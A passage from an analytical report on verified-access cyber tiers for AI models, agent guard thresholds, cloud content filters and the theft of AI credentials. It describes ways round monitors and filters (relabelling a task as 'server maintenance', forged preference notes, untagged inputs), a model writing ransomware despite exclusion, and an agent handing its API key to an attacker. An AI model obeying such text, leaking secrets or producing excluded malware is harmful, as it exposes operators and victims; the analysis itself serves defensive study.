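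Developers can detect when the API has silently fallen back to standard safeguards because the field was missing, since the same field in the response is `null`. The field does not affect which model answers, so a developer who sends `daybreak_red` with the name of an ordinary model gets that model, not GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI suggests that new customers test their access by asking the model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites. A model with reduced refusals may build the exploit and confirm that the patched version resists it. A model without them may decline and offer a tool that only detects the flaw. OpenAI warns that a refusal doesn't prove that access is missing, because the cause may be a wrong key, a wrong model or a policy limit.

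Anthropic's programme has fewer steps. The tier turns on automatically on individual and Team plans, and on a Team plan it applies to every user. Larger customers assign it to a workspace or a role.

### What changes after approval

OpenAI uses the phrase "reduced refusals", and Anthropic has offered approved users "reduced blocking classifiers". Both phrases describe a result without specifying whether a numerical threshold changed. Different ways of reducing blocks let through different harmful requests, so a customer or regulator can't judge the added risk from these phrases alone.

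The published evidence is enough to place some of the changes under the four implementations described earlier.

| Change | Evidence | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier single level, on Opus and Sonnet | Approval lifted blocks on dual use and kept them on prohibited use | Selected categories unblocked |
| Anthropic's current tiers, on Opus and Sonnet | Each tier permits a different list of activities | Probably selected categories; the threshold may also have moved |
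| Mythos for approved users | Approval brings access to a different model | Different model, with further unspecified changes to safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue on GPT-5.6 Sol | Same general-purpose model, "tailored" safeguards | Unknown |
| Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6 Cyber | Model trained for cybersecurity | Different model |
| Daybreak Red on GPT-6 Astra | "Reduced refusals" | Unknown |

OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the model behind the name, so approval in this case must change something around the model or in its instructions, rather than the model itself. The Stack quotes OpenAI describing safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", which could mean a new threshold, a list of exempt categories or a different classifier.

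OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison using the same React flaw. For an ordinary user, either the system flagged the request or GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive alternatives. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit. A higher classifier threshold would explain why the flag disappeared but not why the model stopped declining. Approval may therefore affect both the classifier and the model, though OpenAI showed only one response for the approved user, and a model's answers to the same request can vary.

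OpenAI then asked both models to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with approved access offered a safer check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It is clearly a different model, even though its purpose was to change refusals.

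A customer could learn a little more by sending the same requests under `standard` and `daybreak_blue` and counting only system-level blocks, some of which return the error code `cyber_policy`, and not the model's own refusals. If OpenAI only raised the threshold on one score, standard safeguards should also block every request that Blue blocks. A request that Blue reliably blocks and standard safeguards reliably allow would rule out that explanation. Finding no such request would not confirm it, because exempting a category produces the same pattern.

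### The nationality order of June 2026

A provider can run an access programme only on attributes that it can check. The US government's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to verify in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The order arrived on 12 June and took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models running.

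A customer's internet address or billing country would have been a poor substitute, because both give evidence of where someone is, whereas the order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Applying the blocking rule leads to the same decision Anthropic made. Serving even one foreign national would have broken the order, so a miss would have been very serious, and a large share of the model's users were probably foreign. When a restriction depends on an unknown attribute and violations are that serious, blocking everyone, including people the restriction permits, gives the lowest expected loss.

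On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of named US organizations. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July because the government had lifted the controls, not because Anthropic had found a way to check nationality.

The identity checks that Anthropic now uses for cyber access would not reliably establish nationality either. An individual may present a driver's licence instead of a passport, and a licence usually doesn't show it. A company's registration number is not evidence of its employees' nationalities. To obey a similar order without a general shutdown, Anthropic would need to collect proof of nationality even from people who only want help with an email.

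### Who is left out

Individuals can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Blue tier, but they can't apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing and exploit development. This is a loss for independent researchers, who find many vulnerabilities and sometimes need a working exploit before a software company will take a report seriously. A researcher could register a company, but to qualify with Anthropic, the company would need either a credential in its own name or a year of registration and at least two certified testers. OpenAI notes that some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

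Both companies defend stricter rules for higher tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "from misuse or misalignment". Anthropic says its requirements rise with the level of access. These are good reasons to demand more evidence, but not to require that the applicant be an organization. A researcher with ten years of published work may be easier to verify than a year-old company. The better argument for the requirement is that an organization can supervise its staff and devices. By the odds formula, keeping attackers out also raises a credential's value more than letting every honest user in. The argument would be more convincing with figures for how many legitimate applicants the rule excludes and how many attackers it stops.

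A foreign organization's eligibility can depend on its government. In October 2026 Anthropic listed factors that may lead it to refuse an organization, including the legal environment where the organization operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

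A hospital could reasonably object that it faces the same ransomware gangs wherever it is and has no control over its country's laws. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, since even an honest hospital can't refuse a lawful order from its own government. But help with reading malware is much less useful to a hostile intelligence service than help with attacking a power grid, so the case for refusing a foreign hospital is weaker for Defense Access than for Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible for the highest tier, in the United States and abroad.

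### Private gatekeeping

Anthropic and OpenAI use these programmes to decide which security professionals may use some of the strongest tools in their field. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details about the checks involved. A refused applicant may never learn whether the cause was a policy, a data error or a bad photograph.

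Verification can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized and invited the users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants to its earlier single-level programme by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Under the present rules, an applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

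*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security practitioner's account of joining Anthropic's programme, compares such checks with the rules requiring banks to verify customers' identities and watch for unusual activity. Banks, however, follow laws that legislators wrote and courts interpret, while Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own admission rules. Helton also wonders whether the checks exist to prevent attacks or to limit legal liability. Both motives could lead to the same checks, though a company worried mainly about liability would have less reason to correct wrongful refusals.

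Anthropic argued for due process when it was itself subject to the June order, objecting that the government should block models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company has more freedom to choose its customers than a government has to restrict a company, but a defender who loses access without an explanation has much the same complaint as Anthropic did.

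### Blocks that remain after approval

Approved users are still blocked at times, and many of the causes are administrative. Anthropic ties approval to one organization, so an employee who signs in to a personal account is treated as unapproved. If an organization exceeds the seat limit of a higher tier, access is suspended in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. OpenAI tells users to check the project, key, model and setting before reporting a fault.

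Other blocks come from the safeguards. OpenAI says a request may still look too risky, or too ambiguous to complete safely, even for a Red user. Anthropic says it is still refining its safeguards and reducing false positives for approved work. Some caution is justified because neither programme verifies the target of each request. A vetted tester can still attack a system without its owner's consent, and a thief can use a vetted tester's account. Caution is less justified when the blocked task is on the tier's list of permitted work, such as malware analysis for a responder who has already supplied the evidence the provider asked for.

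The opposite error, allowing work that an approval excludes, may be just as common. Helton applied for access in April 2026 after his question about settings in Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code, was blocked. He was approved for dual-use work a few days later and found the vetting thin. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him, although the approval expressly excluded it. This was one person's test of the earlier programme. He also doesn't report making the same request from an unapproved account, so the result shows that the ban on ransomware was unreliable, but not that verification had weakened it.

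## Thresholds set by where the system is deployed

Even when a user has been verified, the damage a wrong decision would do depends largely on where the model runs. A classifier might give the same moderately suspicious score to a request to reset an employee's password in three different systems.

| | Chat window | Coding agent with network access | Agent in an identity service |
|---|---|---|---|
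| Available tools | None; the model writes instructions | Running code, contacting other machines | Resetting passwords, granting access |
| Data within reach | Whatever the user pastes in | Source code and any keys stored with it | Every employee's login |
| Undoing a mistake | The user can ignore a bad answer | Old file versions come back, but data sent out does not | An administrator can reset the password again, but an intruder may already have logged in |
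| Person to ask | The user | Often nobody, if the agent works overnight | An administrator, in working hours |

The first three rows mainly affect how much harm the blocking rule assigns to a miss, so the same score could justify answering in the chat window but asking for confirmation in the identity service. The last row determines whether confirmation is possible. If nobody is there to answer, the agent has to wait, skip the action or guess.

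Of the three deployment settings, the chat window carries the least risk from mistakes and from hostile instructions that hijack an agent. It is less safe when the user is the attacker, because they can copy a working exploit out of the chat and run it.

### Execute, ask or refuse

*Safety Sentry* tests deployment thresholds on agents that work in office software. Before each action, its guard model receives the user's task, the type of service, the agent's earlier actions and their results, the proposed action and, optionally, a note about the user's preferences. The model then outputs a decision to execute, ask or refuse, along with a reason and, if the decision is to ask, the question.

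The researchers defined the right choice with a rubric of 14 patterns. The guard should execute searches and small, contained updates. It should ask when a payment has no amount, when two files match the same name, when permission came second-hand, or when a single action has large, irreversible effects. It should refuse to leak data, destroy audit records or steal credentials, whatever the user wants.

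To collect examples, the researchers ran nine real open-source applications on their own servers, filled them with invented data and let an agent work without safety checks. They reserved one application, the email server Mailu, for a separate test. The other eight supplied 4,575 actions, and five public benchmarks supplied another 4,628. Two language models labelled every action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 7,767 of the actions and tested it on the remaining 1,436.

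The threshold affects only whether the guard executes an action or asks about it, and a higher threshold produces more questions. In the table, a question is needless if the guard should have executed the action without asking, and missed if the guard executed the action when it should have asked.

| Guard | Correct choices | Needless questions | Missed questions | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
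| Safety Sentry, threshold 0.68 | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 produced the fewest needless questions, but only because it rarely produced any. The trained guard had low rates of both errors, but its thousands of training examples were labelled with the same rubric as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. So although the result is good evidence that a small model can learn one set of rules, it only weakly supports the claim that the guard has better judgement than Opus 4.7.

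The researchers picked the 0.68 threshold by looking at the test results, which usually makes a system look better than it is. When they chose a threshold on separate data instead, they got 0.65 and nearly the same error rates. The training run may matter more, because when they repeated the training with the same design for another comparison, the resulting guard missed 16% of the questions, three times as many as the first.

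Moving the threshold also cannot make the guard refuse the 7% of harmful actions that it failed to refuse. A stricter setting only makes it more likely that a person sees those actions before they happen.

### One guard on three services

The researchers then looked for the best threshold for each of three of the services. They defined it as the threshold that minimized the sum of the two error rates, the rate of needless questions and the rate of missed questions.

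| Service | Use | Researchers' risk rating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaultwarden | Storing passwords | High | 0.78 |
| NocoDB | Structured data | Medium | 0.50 |
| Zammad | Support tickets | Low | 0.38 |

If the probability of executing is 60% of the combined probability of executing and asking, the guard acts on NocoDB and Zammad but asks first on Vaultwarden.

The thresholds differ because the guard's scores are distributed differently on each service, which could reflect a different mix of routine actions or overconfidence on some services. The harm from a leaked password did not affect the thresholds, because the sum gives a missed question the same weight on every service. *Safety Sentry* interprets the differences as riskier deployments settling at more cautious thresholds, but with only three services, the match with the risk ratings could be a coincidence. An operator who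 considered a missed question on Vaultwarden worse than a needless one would set the threshold above 0.78.

The samples are also small. The eight services contributed 688 test actions, an average of 86 each, and these were divided among three possible correct answers. The experiment shows that an operator can adjust one trained guard for different services, but other operators shouldn't copy these numbers.

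The test on Mailu suggests that a guard without local calibration asks more needless questions. On 198 actions from this unfamiliar service, the guard at 0.68 asked needlessly about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, up from 5.1%. It still refused 93.5% of harmful actions and missed 7.7% of questions. When the researchers varied the agent's model and software, missed questions ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%. They acknowledge that finding a good threshold for a new setting may take some trial and tuning.

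### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, more of the guard's questions would be needless than these error rates suggest. A third of the test set's actions deserved a question, but most of what an office agent does is probably routine. If only 50 of 1,000 actions deserved one, the guard would ask roughly 48 needless questions and at most 48 useful ones at the main test's error rates. At the Mailu rates, it would ask 157 needless questions and at most 46 useful ones, so more than three-quarters of its questions would be needless.

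A user who gets mostly pointless approval requests may start approving them without reading them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* lists this among its three objections to thresholds for agents. It cites research on browser security warnings and argues that a threshold tuned only to prevent machine errors will cause users to make mistakes.

A stricter threshold can let through more harm if frequent prompts tire the user. In an invented example, an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a day. A strict guard prompts the user about all ten, but among 200 prompts in total, and the tired user stops only 40% of the harmful actions, so six go through. A more lenient guard prompts the user about only eight of the ten, but among 40 prompts in total, and the user stops 90% of those eight, so about three of the ten go through.

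*Safety Sentry* also aims to avoid this problem, but it measures how often the guard asks, not how well people answer. To choose between the two guards in the example, an operator would need to know how carefully its staff read the questions. It could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test question that they should reject.

The second objection in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* is that user feedback can be unreliable evidence for calibrating a threshold. An operator has to know which actions were right, and the obvious evidence is whether users approved them or complained. But nobody can observe what a user intended, and an approval may mean only that the user was in a hurry or would put up with the result.

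Fatigue makes approval logs misleading. If users approve 99% of questions without reading them, nearly all the questions will look needless in the logs. An operator who relaxes the threshold in response mistakes the users' inattention for evidence that the agent was safe.

The objection doesn't apply to everything an agent does. A company can check afterwards whether an agent stayed within its budget or contacted only permitted machines, and the paper separates such rules from judgements about intent. Independent reviewers can label a sample of the other actions, as in Safety Sentry. Their labels may differ from what a particular user wanted, but they don't depend on how quickly users click "approve".

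### Tying the threshold to reversibility

The third objection is that "be stricter when the risk is higher" means little without a way to measure risk. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes reversibility as the main measure. The harder an action is to undo, the more confident the system should be that the user wants it. Earlier schemes count irreversibility as one factor among several, but the paper puts it first because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

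One practical advantage of the proposal is that an operator can often tell from the tool and its settings whether an action is reversible, without relying on anything the requester wrote. The answer can also differ between companies using the same software, since deleting a record is much less serious when there is a recent backup.

Reversibility alone would often give the wrong threshold. A thank-you email can't be unsent, but it does no harm. An administrator can revoke an intruder's access with one click, but the intruder may already have copied the whole customer database. No answer in a chat window can be taken back, so reversibility cannot distinguish a recipe from an exploit. The Safety Sentry rubric's rule is more sensible: ask before an action that is both irreversible and high-impact.

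Blocking an action can also have irreversible effects. In the paper's example, a user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and then contacts the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the transaction, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

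Under the blocking rule, irreversibility can increase the harm from both a false block and a miss, in which case it no longer indicates which way the operator should move the threshold. The paper proposes giving the user a short summary of what is at stake before stopping, so that the user can choose which loss to accept. This seems right when the user is available, but the paper acknowledges that the user may be asleep or offline and offers no solution for that case.

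The paper also hypothesizes that easy recovery may make developers careless. If software can undo most mistakes automatically, developers have a reason to let agents guess more often, so the paper proposes counting every rollback against the agent that caused it. It is a position paper with no experiments, so its case for reversibility rests on argument alone.

### Thresholds by type of agent

A guard that judges one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it out. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift monitor therefore records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two entries can only rise, so an agent that has read a password stays in the higher sensitivity category for the rest of the task.

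Twelve fixed rules convert this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers used earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent at each level is to commit a violation within a given number of steps. The monitor intervenes when that probability passes a threshold.

The estimated chance of a violation varied widely by task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. Across all the test runs, thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 caught more than 90% of violations and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of safe runs.

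Dhodapkar and Pishori recommend setting the threshold by type of deployment, with a lower and therefore stricter threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. They tested a monitor with separate probability estimates for each of four task categories, but they did not test this recommendation. None of the categories was medical, and they did not compare separate thresholds for different types of agent with a single threshold for all.

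Those estimates already reflect how common violations are in each category, so a lower threshold for medical agents makes sense only if a violation there does more harm or a needless interruption does less harm.

### Filters in two cloud services

Companies that use AI models through a cloud service can already set different thresholds for different applications. The standard filters in Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock mostly cover content such as violence and hate, not malware or exploits, but they show how a provider can share control over a threshold with its customers.

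Microsoft's filter rates the severity of violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead rates how confident its classifier is that the content is harmful. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to low strength blocks only high-confidence detections, while a filter set to high strength also blocks medium- and low-confidence detections. A mild but unmistakable description of violence could therefore pass Microsoft's default filter but be blocked by AWS's filter even at low strength.

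| Change | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a threshold | Any customer, through staff with the Foundry Account Owner role or higher | Account administrators with permission to manage filters |
| Switch a harm filter off | Only customers that Microsoft has approved | Possible with strength "none", unless a filter imposed from above still applies |
| Use different settings for one request | Yes; they replace the model's usual settings | Yes, but imposed filters still apply and the strictest setting wins |
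| Set a minimum across the organization | Owners or policy contributors for the subscription or resource group | Administrators of the organization's management account |

Any Microsoft customer can raise a filter's threshold from medium to high, so that it blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft accepts applications to switch a filter off only from what it calls managed customers, and says that it is not currently possible to become one.

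The names of the settings are easy to misread. In Foundry, a "low" threshold is the strictest because it catches everything from low severity upwards, but Microsoft's overview labels it "least restrictive". Microsoft's setup guide advises customers to start with higher severity thresholds and adjust downward, and describes this as starting restrictive. A customer who follows that advice would start with the most permissive filter. In Bedrock, "high" is the strictest setting, so a team that moves between the services could easily loosen a filter by accident.

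The two services also handle conflicting settings differently. In Foundry, an agent's own filter completely replaces the filter on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filter checks the user's messages and the final answer for violence, but nothing checks what the agent sends to its tools or receives from them. A developer can also override the model's usual filter for a single request by naming another existing filter. Administrators can require minimum settings, but the process Microsoft describes is to scan for models that break the policy and have someone fix them. Administrators can also exempt particular models, for instance for testing.

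Amazon's approach is safer for an organization that doesn't trust every team to configure its own filters. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how a central administrator can impose a filter that individual accounts cannot change, though teams can add restrictions of their own. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reported in April that the feature was available in all AWS commercial regions.

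One setting can undo part of this protection. Bedrock lets the calling software tag which parts of an input the filter should check, so a team could leave the risky part untagged. AWS tells administrators to set the tags to "ignore" to prevent this, but the sample policy in its tutorial sets them to "honor".

### Deployment type inferred from text

Microsoft's Foundry also has a preview feature that recommends filters based on a description of the deployment. It asks the person configuring an agent who will use it, whether it handles sensitive data and whether it can take consequential actions. Public users get stricter filtering than internal teams. Nobody in a later conversation can change these answers, which makes them much better evidence than a claim in a prompt. However, if the company opens an internal agent to its customers, somebody has to update the answers.

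Inferring the type of deployment from the text of a task is much riskier. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that their monitor could identify the task category from the system prompt or task description, perhaps by matching keywords. They expect that mistaking a communication task for system administration would reduce detection, but they did not measure by how much. Their estimates imply that the monitor could miss every violation in such a task, because the probability of a violation in system administration stays below 0.05 and would never reach a threshold of 0.4.

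An attacker who can write part of the task could exploit this. Suppose he sends a support ticket to an agent and describes a request for customer records as "server maintenance". If the monitor picks its category from the ticket, he has disabled the monitor without changing its threshold. A file that describes a live system as a test copy could have the same effect on a coding agent. The experiments with web addresses showed that models often accept such labels without checking the system behind them.

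The preference notes in *Safety Sentry* create a similar weakness. *Safety Sentry* trains its guard to follow notes saying, for example, that the user has approved certain routine changes in advance. On pairs of cases where adding a note changed the right answer, the guard was correct 87% of the time with the note, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Following a note is useful if the user wrote it, but the guard can't distinguish it from an attacker's note with the same wording, so an action that should prompt a question may go ahead. Genuine notes also go out of date. In a separate test on 100 examples, contradictory or outdated notes reduced accuracy from 87% to 81%.

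The permissions the operator gave the agent are better evidence. If an agent can read customer records and send email outside the company, it can leak those records, however the ticket describes the task. If its password opens the live database, it isn't working on a test copy. The software that starts the agent can read these facts from its own configuration and set the threshold before the agent sees any untrusted text.

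## Stolen or misused authorization and the controls that limit it

A user can't fake verified status or an agent's permissions by typing a sentence, but both are tied to an account, a key or a machine that the wrong person can get hold of. Suppose the incident responder passes her identity check and her employer turns on Daybreak Blue for her project. A criminal then copies the project's API key, the secret that her software sends with each request. The provider now sees his questions about malware as coming from an approved project, although he was never approved himself.

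| Route | Who sends the request | What the provider still has right |
|---|---|---|
| Account theft | A thief using the responder's logged-in session | Whose account it is |
| Leaked key | Anyone who finds the key in a file or on a server | Which project the key belongs to |
| Sharing or resale | Colleagues without approval, or a reseller's customers | Who passed the check |
| Insider misuse | An approved employee with a private purpose | Who is asking |
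| Work outside the engagement | An approved tester attacking a system whose owner has not agreed | Who is asking, and usually what job they do |

Better login security helps against people who steal or find a key, but not against an insider or a tester who exceeds their authorization, because they log in with their own credentials.

### Permission to test a particular system

Permission for a security test comes from a particular owner and allows a particular tester to use certain methods on certain systems until a certain date. An identity check establishes only who the tester is.

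Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test two web servers during the first week of March. On one of them, the tester finds a password that opens a database belonging to the hospital's billing supplier. The tester's name, employer and account haven't changed, but the hospital can't give permission to attack its supplier. Testing the two web servers again on 8 March would also be outside the agreement.

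OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Its definition of cyber abuse includes dual-use work done "in excess of granted authorization", which covers her work on the supplier's database. Anthropic requires a further approval for client work. But neither company checks the target of each request, so both treat the tester the same way before and after she moves on to the supplier.

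A provider could attach the scope to the project as a list of addresses with an end date, and have the agent's software refuse to connect to anything else. The servers' owner could confirm the list by placing a code on each server. These controls would suit website tests, but they would do little in malware analysis, where there is often no target to check, or when a tester copies a finished exploit out of the chat and runs it by hand.

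An insider is even harder to catch by looking only at which system is targeted. For example, an administrator who wants to read a colleague's email is attacking a system that his employer owns and that he may legitimately test on other days.

### The market for AI accounts

The strongest models are expensive, which gives criminals a reason to steal access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes criminal uses of AI. The group saw more buyers and sellers of AI accounts on underground markets during 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Demand centred on Claude, Gemini and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin, according to ITmedia's Japanese article on the same report, *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約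 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

Google found a server on which an attacker had collected more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. Infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer, now also search the configuration files of AI tools, where developers often keep keys for paid services in plain text.

When someone logs in, the service gives their browser a session token, which the browser presents with each later request. Anyone who copies the token can present it too, skipping the password and any second login step. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes infostealer data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. Okta counted 561 Anthropic login tokens in the data, 164 of which had not expired when the data appeared on Telegram. *Infostealer Logs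 Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the data also contained 24 working API keys for four AI services.

Resale can make a theft much worse, because one account serves many strangers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports later findings from Google and its incident response business, Mandiant, about Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. If such a key came from a project with reduced safeguards, every subscriber could use the models with those reduced safeguards, even though only one organization had passed the check for them.

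Low prices alone don't prove theft. Kirk also found services that get cheap access by collecting free credits, such as Poison Claude, which had nearly 900 active users. Other criminals register fake accounts in bulk, but these have no verified status, so they are useless to someone looking for a more permissive tier.

The market is good evidence that criminals can steal AI access in large quantities. But most of the buyers in these accounts apparently want cheap computing, so the market is weak evidence about how many attackers would seek out a cyber tier.

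### METR's stolen key

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of a theft (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login.

A flaw in an AI-written application on the server silently switched off the login, leaving the system open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of recently registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its key, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also installed a separate login key for the server so they could come back.

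Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because it often runs large experiments and is used to seeing strange errors. Its dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. METR also received no bill that could have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

METR eventually realized that the extra usage wasn't part of any evaluation. It traced the usage to the researcher's server, revoked their access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company.

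In May, METR received a tip that hackers with apparently financial motives were again targeting it, perhaps to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, tried to phish staff and used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

Nobody has reported that any of the thefts described here involved a verified cyber tier. METR's stolen key worked only for public models. METR treats keys for models without the usual safeguards as more sensitive, and it believes the attackers obtained none of them. The closest case is Helton's test, in which Claude wrote ransomware for him as an approved user, but he was using his own account. A theft from a cyber tier could also go unrecognized, since a reseller who wants cheap access may not know that a key comes with reduced safeguards.

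### What stolen access does to the miss rate

In the worked example, the public threshold of 2.58 misses 7.7% of harmful requests, and the threshold of 3.43 for verified users misses 28.3%. Suppose a provider uses these for a standard tier and a permissive tier. If a share f of harmful requests comes through the permissive tier, the overall miss rate is

**(1 − f) × 7.7% + f × 28.3%.**

If all attackers send the same number of requests, f is also the share of attackers who reach the permissive tier. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and 30% of legitimate users in the permissive tier. The last column gives the threshold the blocking rule would set for the permissive tier if the provider knew that tier's true base rate.

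| Attackers in the permissive tier | Overall miss rate | Base rate in that tier | Correct threshold for that tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9% | 1 in 30,000 | 3.43 |
| 5% | 8.7% | 1 in 6,000 | 3.02 |
| 50% | 18.0% | 1 in 600 | 2.45 |

The damage is limited if only a few attackers get into the permissive tier. If 5% get in, the classifier misses about 87 harmful requests, compared with 77 if there were no permissive tier. If half get in, it misses 180. At that point, the permissive tier should have a stricter threshold than the public tier, because attackers are more likely than legitimate users to be in it.

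The provider chose 3.43 on the assumption that only 1% of attackers would hold the credential. Its records from the first few months might support this, since few attackers would yet have tried to obtain one. But the permissive threshold gives them a reason to try, so a rate measured before they respond would understate the later one. Google also expects the theft of AI access to grow. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports Google's forecast that criminals will come to prefer such theft to secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

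A single thief can also change the base rate, because some attackers send more requests than others. Suppose only 1% of attackers hold the credential, but one of them uses a stolen account to send another 1,000 harmful requests. The tier's base rate rises from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 300, and the correct threshold falls to 2.27. Lowering the threshold that far would raise false blocks among verified users from about 90 to about 3,500. Closing the stolen account would stop the same 1,000 requests and inconvenience one customer. When the harm comes from a few compromised accounts, finding them is much better than lowering the threshold for everyone.

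### What each control can stop

Anthropic and OpenAI use several controls to keep verified access with the people they approved, or to limit the damage when it gets out.

| Control | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Categories that no tier unlocks | Help with the worst requests, whoever sends them | Harmful use of permitted work |
| Access off by default | Reduced safeguards for staff and projects that don't need them | A key stolen from a project that has them |
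| Phishing-resistant login | Fake login pages and reused passwords | A session token stolen after login |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of an old key found in a file or bought weeks later | A thief who still controls the machine |
| Network allowlist | Use of a stolen key from an unapproved address | An insider, or a thief inside the company's network |
| Internal-use limits | Customer products and resale by companies that follow the rules | Secret resale, until someone notices |
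| Data retention with review | Continuing misuse, including by insiders | The first harmful requests |
| Expiry and revocation | Further use of the access | Answers the attacker already has |

#### Logins, keys and networks

Anthropic gives users of Defense Access, the lowest tier, until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop using API keys. Until then, they need some form of multi-factor authentication, and their keys expire every seven days. Organizations that joined the older programme keep their existing terms for their current access, so the new requirements don't immediately cover everyone with reduced safeguards.

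A phishing-resistant login uses something like a passkey, which works only on the real site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. But this protects only the login. Google found that one group set up a fake portal and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. The visitors had already logged in, so a stronger login would not have helped. Chrome now supports a different defence, which ties a session token to one device so that a thief can't use it on another.

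Removing API keys addresses the problem in the METR case, where a researcher had left a long-lived secret on a server. Anthropic recommends replacing them with workload identity federation, in which software proves its identity through the platform it runs on and gets a temporary credential. Developers then have no permanent key to copy into a file. Biometric Update reports that NIST makes a similar recommendation and warns that a static key does not prove who is presenting it.

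Suppose a thief in the worked example sends 50 harmful requests a day for three weeks, the length of time METR's key was in use. The classifier would miss about 81 of the 1,050 requests in the standard tier and about 297 in the permissive tier. If the permissive key expired after seven days, the misses in that tier would fall to about 99. A short expiry can therefore offset most of the extra misses that a permissive threshold causes, provided the thief can't get the next key. METR's attacker might have been able to get it, because the extra login to the server would have worked until METR shut the server down.

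OpenAI requires a network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber, so requests must come from an internet address that the customer has registered. This would make a leaked key useless to most people who found it, but it wouldn't stop an attacker working inside the customer's own systems. In one of Mandiant's cases, the attacker used a developer's exposed token to enter a company's Google Cloud account, then switched on Google's AI services and ran them at the company's expense. An allowlist that included the company's cloud servers could have let this attacker's requests through.

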